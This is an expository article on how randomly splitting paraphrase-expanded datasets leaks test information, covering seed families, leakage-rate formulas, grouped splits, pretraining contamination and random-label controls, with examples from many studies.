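# Test set leakage when paraphrased datasets are split at random

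## Seeds, paraphrases and what a test score estimates

Test set leakage occurs when a model's training data contains information about the examples later used to test it. It usually raises the score above what the model would get on new examples. Paraphrasing is a common cause. A team writes or collects a small number of labelled texts, has a language model reword each one many times, and pools the results. If the team then splits the pool at random into training and test sets, many test rows will be rewordings of training rows. A model can get those rows right by matching them to their counterparts in the training set, even if it could not handle an unfamiliar text.

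### What the score estimates

A supervised model learns from labelled examples, which researchers usually divide into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to make choices around training, such as which of several models to keep and when to stop. The test set is used only at the end, to measure the finished model. If it influences the choice of model, it has become part of training. In *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, a guide for researchers, Lones (2021; published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024 as *Avoiding common machine learning pitfalls*) advises using the test set only once.

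The quantity that the test set is there to estimate is the generalisation error, which the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of course notes, defines as the expected loss on a random future example. Loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the expected loss is then just the error rate. In symbols,

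$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $X$ is a text, $Y$ its true label, $f$ the trained model and $L$ the loss, and the expectation runs over all the texts the model might meet in use. Nobody can compute this, so one takes the average over $n$ test rows instead:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i)).$$

The average $\hat{R}$ matches $R(f)$, give or take sampling error, only if each test row is a fresh draw from the population of future texts, whatever rows $f$ was trained on. Suppose instead that someone made each test row by rewording a training row. Once the training set is fixed, each test row must be close to a particular text that $f$ was trained on, so it is not a fresh draw from the population. The average then estimates the error on rewordings of training texts instead of $R(f)$.

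The score calculation does not reveal a faulty split. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out that repeating such a split many times only makes the wrong answer more stable. They also stress that a stored row may not be an independent unit. Twenty adjacent segments of one person's brain recording still represent one person, and if the model is meant for new patients, the patient is the unit that must be new at test time. For a paraphrased dataset, the corresponding unit is usually the original text.

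Taxonomies of leakage tend to list copies that appear on both sides of the split separately from dependence between training and test units. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a documentation page built on one such taxonomy, treats the two as a single phenomenon at different levels, the row and the unit it came from. Paraphrased data fit this description well, because a reworded row is both a near copy of another row and a second record of the same source.

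### One seed and its variants

Suppose a shop wants software that sorts customers' messages by what the customer is asking for: a refund, a replacement, news of a delivery, or something else. An employee writes a message about a kettle and labels it "refund". This original item is a **seed**. The dataset's builder asks a language model to rewrite the seed in three ways, keeping its meaning and request but changing the wording and word order. Later the builder has the model rewrite one of those three messages under the same instruction and keeps one result as a fourth.

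| Row | Text | Label | Made from | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K0 | The kettle I ordered on Monday arrived with a cracked lid, and I would like my money back. | refund | (written by hand) | K0 |
| K1 | The kettle I ordered on Monday came with a cracked lid, and I would like a refund. | refund | K0 | K0 |
| K2 | I would like my money back, because the lid of the kettle I ordered on Monday was cracked when it arrived. | refund | K0 | K0 |
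| K3 | Monday's order turned up damaged: there is a crack in the kettle's lid. Please refund me. | refund | K0 | K0 |
| K4 | Can you reimburse me? The water boiler you sent has a split in its top. | refund | K3 | K0 |

K1 to K4 are **variants**, which are rows made by rewording, templating or otherwise altering a seed. A seed and all its variants, including variants of variants such as K4, form a **seed family**. The **lineage**, shown in the last column of the table, records which seed each row came from. Rows in the same family can differ a lot. K1 is almost identical to the seed, while K4 no longer mentions Monday and shares only the words "the" and "a" with the seed.

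A person labelled K0 as a refund request, and the software copied that label to the other four rows. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026), which describes a project to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency, reports labels copied in the same way, but to rows made from templates instead of paraphrases. The generator kept one sentence about fever and a rash fixed and varied the greeting, the time expression and the closing line around it. All 446 resulting rows carry the urgent label "because the seed carries it", and Bayizere counts them as one observation.

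Copying the label is safe only if the rewording preserves whatever the label depends on. If the language model had turned K3 into a request for a new lid, "refund" would be the wrong label. Builders write their instructions to prevent such changes. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to write three paraphrases of the sentence that translates each sign-language video, with instructions to keep tense, register and content the same. Some outputs were still nearly literal copies and others strayed too far, so they had to be filtered. The original and its three paraphrases were then stored as four separate training examples. This is the normal way to store such data, but without a lineage column, four rows from one family look the same as four rows from unrelated sources.

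### Why people expand data this way

Lones gives two reasons for expanding a dataset: too little data overall, or too little of some class. Research on the first case starts with very little data. In *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) began some of their experiments with ten or twenty labelled sentences.

Dataset builders may expand rare classes much more than common ones. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of Reddit posts in which 500 original posts about schizophrenia had been expanded to 35,000 rows, while the plentiful posts about suicidal thoughts were left unchanged. The expansion used synonym substitution and random word deletion, without a language model, but a language model can serve the same purpose.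 *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era* (2025) compares methods for classifying emotions in text. One set-up kept as many GPT paraphrases as possible, and another added an equal number to each class. When a builder fills rare classes up to a fixed size, the class with the fewest seeds ends up with the largest families.

Seeds take more work to produce than rows. Bayizere's software produced a million rows in about two minutes, but a Kinyarwanda speaker had to rewrite the first inventory of seeds. A non-speaker had drafted it from English clinical concepts, and it was grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. Bayizere concludes that a requirement stated in rows constrains only the quantity that is easy to produce, not the number of independently written sources. The same is true of any dataset that a language model has expanded.

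It is less clear that paraphrasing helps much. Piedboeuf and Langlais trained their classifiers for longer, and tuned them more carefully, than earlier studies had. Most of the benefit of rewording then vanished, and repeating the original sentences did about as well. Asking a language model for new sentences, from a description of the task or from a few examples, did help. In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, Inoshita (2026) compared eleven methods on seven datasets and found that no method based on a language model beat one that only reuses real training sentences from the rare classes. Both studies added rows only to the training set, so their results concern training. But they suggest that if a model learns little from a reworded row beyond what it learned from the seed, that row is unlikely to be much of a new test item.

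### Expanding before or after the split

A dataset builder who starts with a list of seeds can paraphrase them either before or after splitting the data into training and test sets.

A builder who splits before expanding divides the seeds into training and test sets, then paraphrases only the training seeds. If K0 falls in the test set, the builder never writes K1 to K4. The test set therefore contains only originals, and no family is split between the two sets. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detection of Mental Health Conditions and Cyberbullying* (2025) follows this order and calls it "split-then-balance". It merges ten collections of posts, removes identical posts and sets aside a fifth of the remainder for testing. It then expands the scarce classes in the training set and leaves the test set with its natural, uneven class sizes.

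A builder who expands and then splits rewords every seed, pools the rows and divides the pool, usually with a **random split**, which assigns each row to the training or the test set independently of its family. If K2 lands in the test set while the other four members of the kettle family go to training, K2 is a **linked test item**, meaning a test row with at least one other member of its seed family in the training set. Boulila and colleagues also count an original post in the test set as linked if its altered versions are in training, since the model has still trained on that post's content. The share of test rows that are linked is the **leakage rate**, and it depends heavily on the size of the families.

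Lones's guide warns against this order in a section headed "Don't do data augmentation before splitting your data". A model may fit the quirks of the altered rows, and a test set that also contains altered rows cannot reveal this. More seriously, the test set may, in the worst case, consist "mostly" of variants of training samples. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019), a review of brain-scan classifiers, lists the same mistake, which it calls a "late split", among the main causes of leakage. Its example is images made from one original appearing in both the training and test sets.

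Taken literally, the rule is slightly stricter than necessary. Leakage depends on whether a family can end up on both sides of the split, and a builder who has already expanded the data can prevent that with a **grouped split**, which assigns whole groups, such as seed families, to one side. Baygin and colleagues recommend this for sources and their derivatives. *Small Is Enough* (2026), a study of rewriting AI-edited text in a user's own style, derives several rows from each source paragraph and splits the data by paragraph identifier rather than by row. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of how women describe health concerns, applies a rule called "paraphrase-family exclusion", which also covers translations and changes of register.

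A grouped split still differs slightly from splitting before paraphrasing. It leaves reworded rows in the test set unless the builder removes them, so Lones's objection about the quirks of altered text still applies. It also requires a record of which source each row came from. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of machine-written documents, stores an identifier for the brief behind each of its newer documents, so documents from the same brief can be kept on the same side of the split. Its older documents predate the identifier and are still split individually.

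When the lineage exists, a builder can score the same data both ways. The **inflation** is the score under a random split minus the score under a grouped split, and its size has to be measured. The validation set needs the same care as the test set, because if K2 is in it while K1 is in training, the builder may well choose the model that is best at recognising kettles.

### Split leakage and pretraining contamination

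Since the arrival of large language models, most discussion of leaked test data has concerned a different kind of leak, which happens during pretraining. Before anyone adapts a language model to a task, its developer pretrains it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, which can include published test questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls this nearly inevitable because developers now try to use almost all the text they can get. Keeping test data out of training is a basic requirement, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) observes that this has become hard to verify at the scale of pretraining.

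*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the field has no unified definition of contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the word for one form of leakage, the presence of the benchmark itself in the training material. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) extends it to any training data from roughly the same distribution as the test, with two random splits of one benchmark as its example. By that definition, even a flawless grouped split would be contaminated, because its two sides still resemble each other. The narrower definition is more useful for telling the two problems apart.

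Leaks from a random split and leaks from pretraining differ in who causes them and who can fix them. If the shop's employees wrote their messages last week and never published them, no pretraining corpus can contain them, but a random split of the expanded file still leaks. The builder caused that leak and can fix it by splitting the file again by family and retraining the classifier. If the shop instead splits the file correctly by family and publishes everything, a language model pretrained a year later may have seen both the training and test sets. The shop cannot remove the text from another company's model and usually cannot check whether it is there. Comparing a random split with a grouped split would not reveal the problem either, since the same pretraining affects both scores.

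In both leaks, the test row is no longer independent of the data that shaped the model, and rewording does not restore that independence. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact contamination, where a test item $d$ is itself in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where the training data contain $F(d)$ for some transformation $F$, such as rephrasing. The kettle family also fits the second definition when K2 is the test item and K1 is in the training set, and a search for identical strings would flag neither row.

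## How a random split separates members of one family

Suppose the shop randomly assigns 80% of its rows to the training set, and K2, one of the reworded kettle messages, lands in the test set. K2 is linked unless the other four members of its family are all left out of the training set too. Each is left out with probability 0.2, so all four are left out with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The chance that K2 is linked is therefore 99.84%.

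### The chance that a test row is linked

The same reasoning works for a family of any size. Let $k$ be the number of rows in the family, counting the seed, and let $t$ be the share of all rows that go to training. If one member is in the test set, then

$$P(\text{linked}) \approx 1 - (1 - t)^{k-1}.$$

| Family size $k$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.8$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 90% |
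| 3 | 75% | 96% | 99% |
| 5 | 93.75% | 99.84% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 99.80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At the common training share of 80%, four in five test rows have a relative in the training set if each seed has one paraphrase. With four paraphrases per seed, almost all of them do. A dataset of 1,000 such families has 5,000 rows, of which 1,000 go to the test set. On average, fewer than two of those have no relative in training, and a typical one has three. Shrinking the training set is a poor remedy, since 59% of these test rows would still have a relative in training even if only a fifth of the data went there.

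The formula is approximate because it treats the placement of each row as a separate coin toss. Splitting software usually shuffles the rows and sends a fixed number to training. Say that $n$ of $N$ rows go to training and that one member of the family is in the test set. The other $k-1$ members are then a random draw from the remaining $N-1$ rows, of which $N-n-1$ are outside the training set. The exact probability follows from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

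$$P(\text{linked}) = 1 - \binom{N-n-1}{k-1} \bigg/ \binom{N-1}{k-1}.$$

For 20 families of five, with 80 of the 100 rows in training, the exact probability that a test row has at least one family member in training is 99.90%, compared with 99.84% if rows are assigned independently. The exact figure is slightly higher because the test row already occupies one of the 20 places outside training. With thousands of rows, the difference is negligible.

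Validation rows count as outside training in both formulas, so a test row whose relatives all fall in the validation set is not linked.

Families of four or five are realistic for text that a language model has reworded. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) tested whether classifiers can still tell human research ideas from machine-written ones after repeated paraphrasing. It expanded 1,692 ideas into 6,768 rows by rewording each in four styles. The researchers kept all paraphrases from the same research problem on one side of the split. If they had instead split the rows at random, with 80% for training, all but about 11 of the roughly 1,350 test rows (about 99.2%) would have had a relative in training.

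### Why stratification and cross-validation do not help

Many builders use a stratified split, which divides each class separately so that the training and test sets have the same mix of labels. Stratifying does not keep families together. Variants inherit the label of their seed, so the whole kettle family is in the "refund" class, and the split still divides it at random between the training and test sets. The formula still holds, with $N$ and $n$ counting only the rows of that class.

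*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect false answers from language models, describes the problem in a dataset with several questions about each scientist. An ordinary stratified 80/20 split put questions about the same person on both sides, although no row appeared twice. A stratified split can avoid this if the builder groups related rows first. In the data for *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which compares models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, 16 chatbots answered every question, so each question could recur 16 times or more. The researchers put all rows with the same question on one side and balanced the labels as far as that allowed.

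Cross-validation divides the data into $m$ equal parts, called folds, and trains $m$ models, each tested on a different fold and trained on the others. The training share is $t = 1 - 1/m$, which is 0.8 for five folds and 0.9 for ten. The table above applies to these values of $t$, and more folds mean more leakage. When each fold is a single row, every row that has a relative is linked.

Drawing a new random split does not help, for the same reason. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, found that 35.19% of test documents and 35.38% of validation documents had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The audit concludes that splitting the collection again cannot remove the overlap. As long as the duplicates remain in the pool and nothing keeps them on the same side of the split, one random split will leak about as much as another.

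### Family sizes in a mental-health corpus

The Reddit corpus of Boulila and colleagues allows a test of the formula on real data. It has 262,276 rows in four classes, with 149,195 original posts and 113,081 altered copies. The researchers first measured leakage in an ordinary stratified split, with 80% of the rows for training and 10% each for validation and testing, before repairing it. The table compares their measured rates with the rates the formula gives if every family in a class has the average size.

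| Class | Original posts | Altered copies | Mean family size | Formula, at the mean size | Measured leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 500 | 34,500 | 70.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Anxiety | 5,210 | 34,790 | 7.7 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Depression | 16,209 | 43,791 | 3.7 | 98.7% | 94.7% |
| Suicidal ideation | 127,276 | 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

The formula gets the pattern right but overstates the rate for anxiety and, more noticeably, for depression. The reason is that families in a class differ in size. Take a family of one and a family of seven. Their average size is four, for which the formula gives 99.2%. But one of the eight rows has no relatives and can never be linked, so the true rate is about 87.5%. For a dataset with families of sizes $k_1, k_2, \dots$, the expected leakage rate is an average over rows:

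$$L \approx \frac{\sum_i k_i \left[1 - (1-t)^{k_i - 1}\right]}{\sum_i k_i}.$$

Boulila and colleagues report only the mean, median and largest family size in each class, so this sum cannot be worked out exactly. It can be approximated by assuming that each altered copy was made from an original post picked at random. For depression, the number of copies per post would then roughly follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.7, and about one post in fifteen would have no copies. Under that assumption the sum gives 95.2% for depression, against a measured 94.7%, and 99.85% for anxiety, against a measured 99.5%. The unevenness that random picking produces accounts for most of the gap for depression, but for less than a third of the much smaller gap for anxiety. The real families probably varied more in size than random picking would make them, especially in the anxiety class.

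The leakage rate across the whole corpus was 50.2%, but this is a poor guide to the rate in any one class. Nearly half the rows are posts about suicidal thoughts, which nobody had expanded, so the overall rate could not have exceeded about 51.5% even if every row in the other three classes had been linked. In the schizophrenia class, every test row was linked, but a builder who saw only the overall figure might conclude that half of each class was still a fair test.

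### Linked rows that a search for shared wording misses

Boulila and colleagues first checked the random split for test rows that shared most of their five-word sequences with a training row. They found 7,622 among the 26,228 test rows, or 29.1%, and almost exactly the same proportion among the validation rows. They then traced each altered copy to an original post and found that 13,164 test rows, or 50.2%, had a family member in training. Most of these were altered copies, but 1,945 were original posts whose copies had gone to training.

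Deleting every row flagged by the first audit would have left 18,606 test rows, of which 5,588, or 30.0%, were still linked. The audit's search for shared wording therefore found 7,576 of the 13,164 linked rows, just under 58%. The other 46 rows it flagged had no family member in training. They may have been reposts, which the researchers later found among the original posts.

The 30.0% figure understates the remaining leak because most of the surviving rows are posts about suicidal thoughts, which cannot be linked. The published counts imply that 94% to 95% of the surviving rows from the three expanded classes were linked, compared with 97.5% before any deletion. Filtering by shared wording would have removed more than half the test rows in those classes and left the rest nearly as leaky as before.

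Some of these numbers are less certain than others because the corpus marks which rows are altered copies but does not record which post each copy came from. The researchers had to infer the parent, and chose the original in the same class with the most similar wording, giving more weight to rarer words. The median similarity was above 0.98 out of a maximum of 1 in every class, and only 9 of the 113,081 copies scored below 0.5. But the researchers point out that a high score shows only that some original resembles the copy, and that they may have picked the wrong one where several originals are nearly identical.

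Wrong matches cannot affect the mean family sizes, which depend only on the numbers of originals and copies. They could change the schizophrenia result only slightly, because it has 69 copies for every original. The depression rate is more sensitive because many of its families are small, so one wrong match can make an isolated post look linked or a linked post look isolated. However, the estimate of 95.2%, which doesn't use the inferred parents, is close to the measured rate.

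Another limitation is that the copies came from swapping synonyms and deleting random words, not from a language model. This does not affect the leakage formula, which depends on how many rows a family has, not on how they were made. But a language model can replace nearly all the wording, as it did in K4, so a search for shared wording would probably find less than 29.1% of the leak in a paraphrased corpus.

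The audit also covers only links created by altering posts. The merged file no longer had author names, discussion threads or dates, so the researchers could not check whether the same person had written posts in both the training and test sets. The 0% for suicidal ideation means that the class had no altered copies, but its test posts may still be related to training posts in other ways.

### Leakage rates in other datasets

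Random splits can leak heavily even when nobody has deliberately expanded the data. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied 1.26 million descriptions of purchases by two US state governments. Public bodies buy the same things repeatedly, and under a random split about 61% of the test rows in each collection matched the text of a training row, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, found the same problem in photographs of data-centre hardware. They grouped near-duplicates, such as resized or watermarked copies of one photograph, and reported a leakage rate of 75% for a random split and zero for a split that keeps the groups together. These rates may not be typical, since researchers who suspect a leak are more likely to measure it.

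A row assembled from several parts may have no single seed to trace. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built most of a dataset of harmless requests and of attacks on language models by combining 12 task descriptions with 48 short documents and adding an instruction. When Akhi set aside a random tenth of the training pool, 70.1% of the rows set aside began with the same 50 characters as a row that remained. This measures only part of the overlap. The combined prompts open with the task description, so two rows could share a document or an added instruction and still begin differently.

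A leak can also arise between datasets that a builder has split separately. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, studied the names of Python packages that seven language models had recommended when writing code. Some of the packages did not exist, and an attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to install it. Sahu had trained a classifier for each model to spot suspect names, using a random 75/25 split of that model's rows. To find out whether a classifier trained on one model's recommendations would work on another's, the researchers then tested each classifier on the test rows of the other six models.

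The seven splits were random and independent, so a name in one model's test set could easily be in another model's training set. Of the 464 distinct names, 210 (45%) appeared for at least two models and 42 for all seven. These shared names made up a larger share of the rows than of the names, much as large families do in a paraphrased dataset, so 72.9% of the cross-model test rows repeated a name that the classifier had trained on.

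Unlike paraphrases, these repeats were exact. The classifier's ten features depended only on the package's name and public registration details, not on which language model had suggested it, and every shared name always had the same label, so the test row duplicated a training row. Raj and Sahu corrected this by first splitting the 464 names into training and test sets, then applying the same split to all seven models.

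Even a non-random split can leak completely if it groups rows by the wrong thing. Bayizere had divided an earlier version of the Kinyarwanda corpus into groups and kept each group entirely in training or evaluation, but the same symptom phrase could occur in more than one group. All 114,321 evaluation rows contained a phrase that was also in training. The project's records had listed this overlap from the start, alongside two checks that found no group on both sides and no evaluation row that matched a training row word for word.

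## How a model gains from a variant it has trained on

A linked test item inflates the score only if the model is more likely to label it correctly than it would be for an item from a new seed. If K1 is in the shop's training set and its variant K2 is in the test set, the model can label K2 correctly without having learned much about what refund requests have in common.

### From the training row to the answer

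The first step is that K1 and K2 both have the label "refund", copied from K0, so K1's label is also right for K2.

Next, the model has to treat the two texts alike. A text classifier converts each message into a list of numbers, its representation, and computes the label from those numbers. Language models tend to give texts with similar content similar representations, so K1 and K2 are probably close together and far from a message about a late sofa.

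Training on K1 has made the model more likely to output "refund" at K1's representation, and the output usually changes little between nearby representations. The model is therefore likely to output "refund" for K2 as well, even if whatever general rule it has learned would give the wrong label for K2.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is the extreme case because it learns no rule. It stores every training row, finds the stored row most similar to each test row, and copies that row's label. If the stored row comes from the same seed and has the same label, the classifier is right however hard the message is to classify. For a message from a new seed, it has to copy the label of an unrelated message, which may be wrong.

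In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) tested this on three collections of factual questions with random splits. No question appeared twice word for word, but they checked 1,000 test questions from each collection and found that 27.5% to 33.6% had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Of 100 such pairs that they examined, 81 differed by only a word or two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one collection, Natural Questions.

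| System | Paraphrase in training | New question, answer occurs in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, comparing words | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Nearest neighbour, comparing learned representations | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART, a language model answering from memory | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B, a much larger one | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks up Wikipedia passages | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

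The two nearest-neighbour systems differ only in how they measure similarity. Using learned representations raised the score on questions with a paraphrase in training by 12.6 points, which supports the second step above. The better system still failed on about three in ten of these questions, presumably in part because the most similar training question was not always the paraphrase. BART's results closely resemble those of a lookup table, while Fusion-in-Decoder answered many new questions and gained less from the overlap.

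The zeros in the last column are unavoidable because a nearest-neighbour system can only return answers it has stored. The shop's classifier would do better on new seeds because it has only a handful of labels, so the nearest unrelated message may happen to be another refund request.

### The score as a weighted average

Accuracy under a random split is an average over linked and unlinked test items. If $L$ is the leakage rate and $s_{\text{linked}}$ and $s_{\text{unlinked}}$ are the model's scores on the two kinds of item, then

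$$S_{\text{random}} = L \, s_{\text{linked}} + (1 - L) \, s_{\text{unlinked}}.$$

Suppose that 99% of the test items are linked, and that the model gets 97% of those right but only 75% of the items from new seeds. The reported score is

$$0.99 \times 0.97 + 0.01 \times 0.75 = 0.9678,$$

or about 0.968, which is 21.8 points above the score on new seeds. The reported score also hardly responds to the model's ability on new seeds. If that fell from 75% to 50%, the score would only drop from 96.8% to 96.5%.

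Subtracting $s_{\text{unlinked}}$ from both sides gives the excess:

$$S_{\text{random}} - s_{\text{unlinked}} = L \, (s_{\text{linked}} - s_{\text{unlinked}}).$$

The excess is zero only if there are no linked items ($L = 0$) or the model scores equally well on linked and unlinked items. The scores can be equal because the model is too simple to exploit a variant in the training set, or because the task is so easy that training on a variant doesn't improve the score.

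This excess equals the inflation only if the model would score $s_{\text{unlinked}}$ under a grouped split, which is roughly true at best. The few unlinked items in a random split come mostly from small families, which may not be typical. A random split also puts at least one member of nearly every family into training, while a grouped split with the same training share leaves out a fifth of the families. The model from the grouped split is therefore trained on fewer seeds and may be slightly worse. The formula is exact for accuracy but only approximate for scores that are not averages over rows.

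*Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) is a study of product recognition in shop photographs. When the researchers split the images by shuffled filename, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical twin in the training set. The model got 43.8% of the test images with a twin right and 28.7% of the rest. By the formula, its overall score was about 37.8%, or 9.1 points above its score on images without a twin.

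Some of that gap may not come from leakage, because photographs that occur more than once could show products that are easier to recognise. A fairer comparison would keep the test items fixed and change only whether their near-duplicates are in the training set. Lobandi and colleagues built their hardware benchmark with a similar comparison in mind. Their grouped split withholds a near-duplicate from training for 37% of the test images, and they use those images to measure the effect of leakage.

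Under the formula, the excess also grows in proportion to $L$. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research on language models, tested this by fine-tuning a code model to detect vulnerable functions, then repeating the training with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test set added to the training data. The model's F1 score, which balances missed vulnerabilities against false alarms, rose almost linearly with the share leaked. Leaking 20% of the test set added 0.08 to 0.11, depending on the dataset. If F1 behaves roughly like an average, the gap between leaked and unleaked functions is about 0.40 to 0.55. The leaked rows were exact copies, so paraphrases would probably produce a smaller gap.

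The gain also depends on how similar the test item is to its variant in the training set. *Refnd* (2026), which describes a tool for splitting related data, grouped the test proteins in a random split by their similarity to the nearest training protein. A small neural network's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.729 for proteins at least 80% identical to a training protein, but at 0.498 for those at most 50% identical. The gap was smaller for a linear model, at 0.631 against 0.448. A leakage rate counts every linked item equally, so test scores can be inflated by quite different amounts on two datasets with the same rate.

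### The random-label control

A builder can test whether a model recognises families by making recognition the only way to succeed. For the shop's data, the procedure is:

1. Shuffle the labels among the seeds, ignoring what the messages ask for.
2. Give every variant the new label of its seed.
3. Split the rows at random, as in the original experiment.
4. Train the model on the new labels and score it against them.
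5. Repeat with fresh shuffles, since a single shuffle may match the true labels by luck.

Shuffling labels between families of paraphrases, so that all members of a family get the same new label, tests whether a model recognises those families. For example, a complaint about a cracked lid (K0) and its paraphrases (K1 to K4) might all be relabelled "delivery". Nothing in their text points to that label, so a model can reliably predict it for K2 in the test set only by matching K2 to its relatives in the training set. Accuracy above chance therefore shows that the model recognises families. Under a grouped split, which keeps each family entirely in training or entirely in test, accuracy should be at chance on average. Shuffling the labels row by row would not work as a test, because K1 and K2 would receive unrelated labels and recognising the family would no longer help.

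Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) developed this control for medical recordings in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*. In their data, one person's recordings correspond to a seed family. They shuffled the diagnoses among people, so that all of a person's recordings still shared one label, and then split the recordings at random. They scored the results by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

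In smartphone voice recordings from 22 people, half of whom had Parkinson's disease, the AUC with shuffled diagnoses centred on 0.95 over 1,000 shuffles. The AUC with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled results, so the classifier seemed to be identifying people and learning little or nothing about the disease. In a finger-tapping test, also with 22 people, the true diagnoses gave a higher AUC than nearly all the shuffles, so that classifier had learned something about the disease as well as recognising people. The shuffled AUCs tended to fall as the researchers included more people, since telling 240 voices apart is harder than telling 22 apart.

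*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied the same control to movement recordings. It also tested recognition directly by training classifiers to identify the child who made each movement. Under a random split, the classifiers were right every time.

The highest score one can expect on the control follows from the leakage rate. If chance accuracy is $c$, a model that recognises every linked item and guesses on the rest scores

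$$L + (1 - L)\,c.$$

With $L = 0.99$ and two equally common labels, the limit is 99.5%. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the equivalent limit for words. They studied **probes**, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. To test how much a probe could memorise, they gave each English word a random part-of-speech tag and used it wherever the word occurred. A linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right and a small neural network got 92.8%, although they scored almost the same on the real tags (97.2% and 97.3%). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters would reach the limit by returning the tag a word had in training or, for an unfamiliar word, the most common tag.

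When the control's labels are random, the model can learn only which family each row belongs to, but the true labels also let it learn what refund requests have in common. It may then do nearly as well on new seeds as on variants of seeds it has trained on, so a high score on the control does not show how much leakage inflates the score with true labels.

### Duplicate activations in a probe

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained probes to distinguish the versions by their activations. The probes were almost perfect, but they might have been detecting some trace of fine-tuning that had nothing to do with wrong answers. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more models on random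 data unrelated to honesty and trained a probe to tell those two apart.

Zolfaghari built the control to be uninformative, but the probe's AUC was close to 1.0 in ordinary stratified cross-validation. Duplicate activation vectors appeared to be the cause. Zolfaghari had averaged the activations over each text, and short or templated responses could yield identical or nearly identical averages. When two such vectors were in different folds, the probe could classify the held-out one by matching it to the one it had trained on. Zolfaghari confirmed this by searching for bit-for-bit identical vectors and checking which folds they were in, then grouped the duplicates so that no cluster could span two folds.

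After this correction, the AUC was still about 0.99 to 1.00 in all five models, from the first layer onwards. Fine-tuning leaves a strong trace of its own, which the probe could detect in vectors without a twin. So the leak, though real, can have added at most about 0.01 to the AUC. This is close to the second case in which the excess is zero, with almost equal scores on linked and unlinked items.

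The same study gives some reason to doubt that rewordings always have similar representations. When Zolfaghari applied the honesty probes to paraphrased questions, their AUC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59. This evidence is weakened by the possibility that the models were fine-tuned with different settings from those in the main experiment. Still, two wordings can be similar in most respects and differ in the feature that a probe relies on. A builder could run a random-label control on their own data to test whether the model can match rewordings.

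### Which models gain most

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports the most extensive measurements, covering 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes each. Roth ran five-fold cross-validation twice on each dataset, with the same folds and random seed, once without leakage and once with copies of some test rows in the training data. The duplication rate was 5%, 10% or 30%. The difference in AUC between the two runs is the gain from the copies.

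Roth reports the gains as an effect size, which is the mean gain across datasets divided by the standard deviation of the gains. A small gain that recurs on nearly every dataset can therefore have a large effect size.

| Algorithm | 5% duplication | 10% duplication | 30% duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
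| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Roth attributes the order to how readily each algorithm memorises individual rows. Naive Bayes summarises each class with a few statistics, which one extra row barely changes. An unrestricted decision tree can keep dividing the data until it fits every training row exactly. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a different sample of rows, which dilutes the effect of any one copy.

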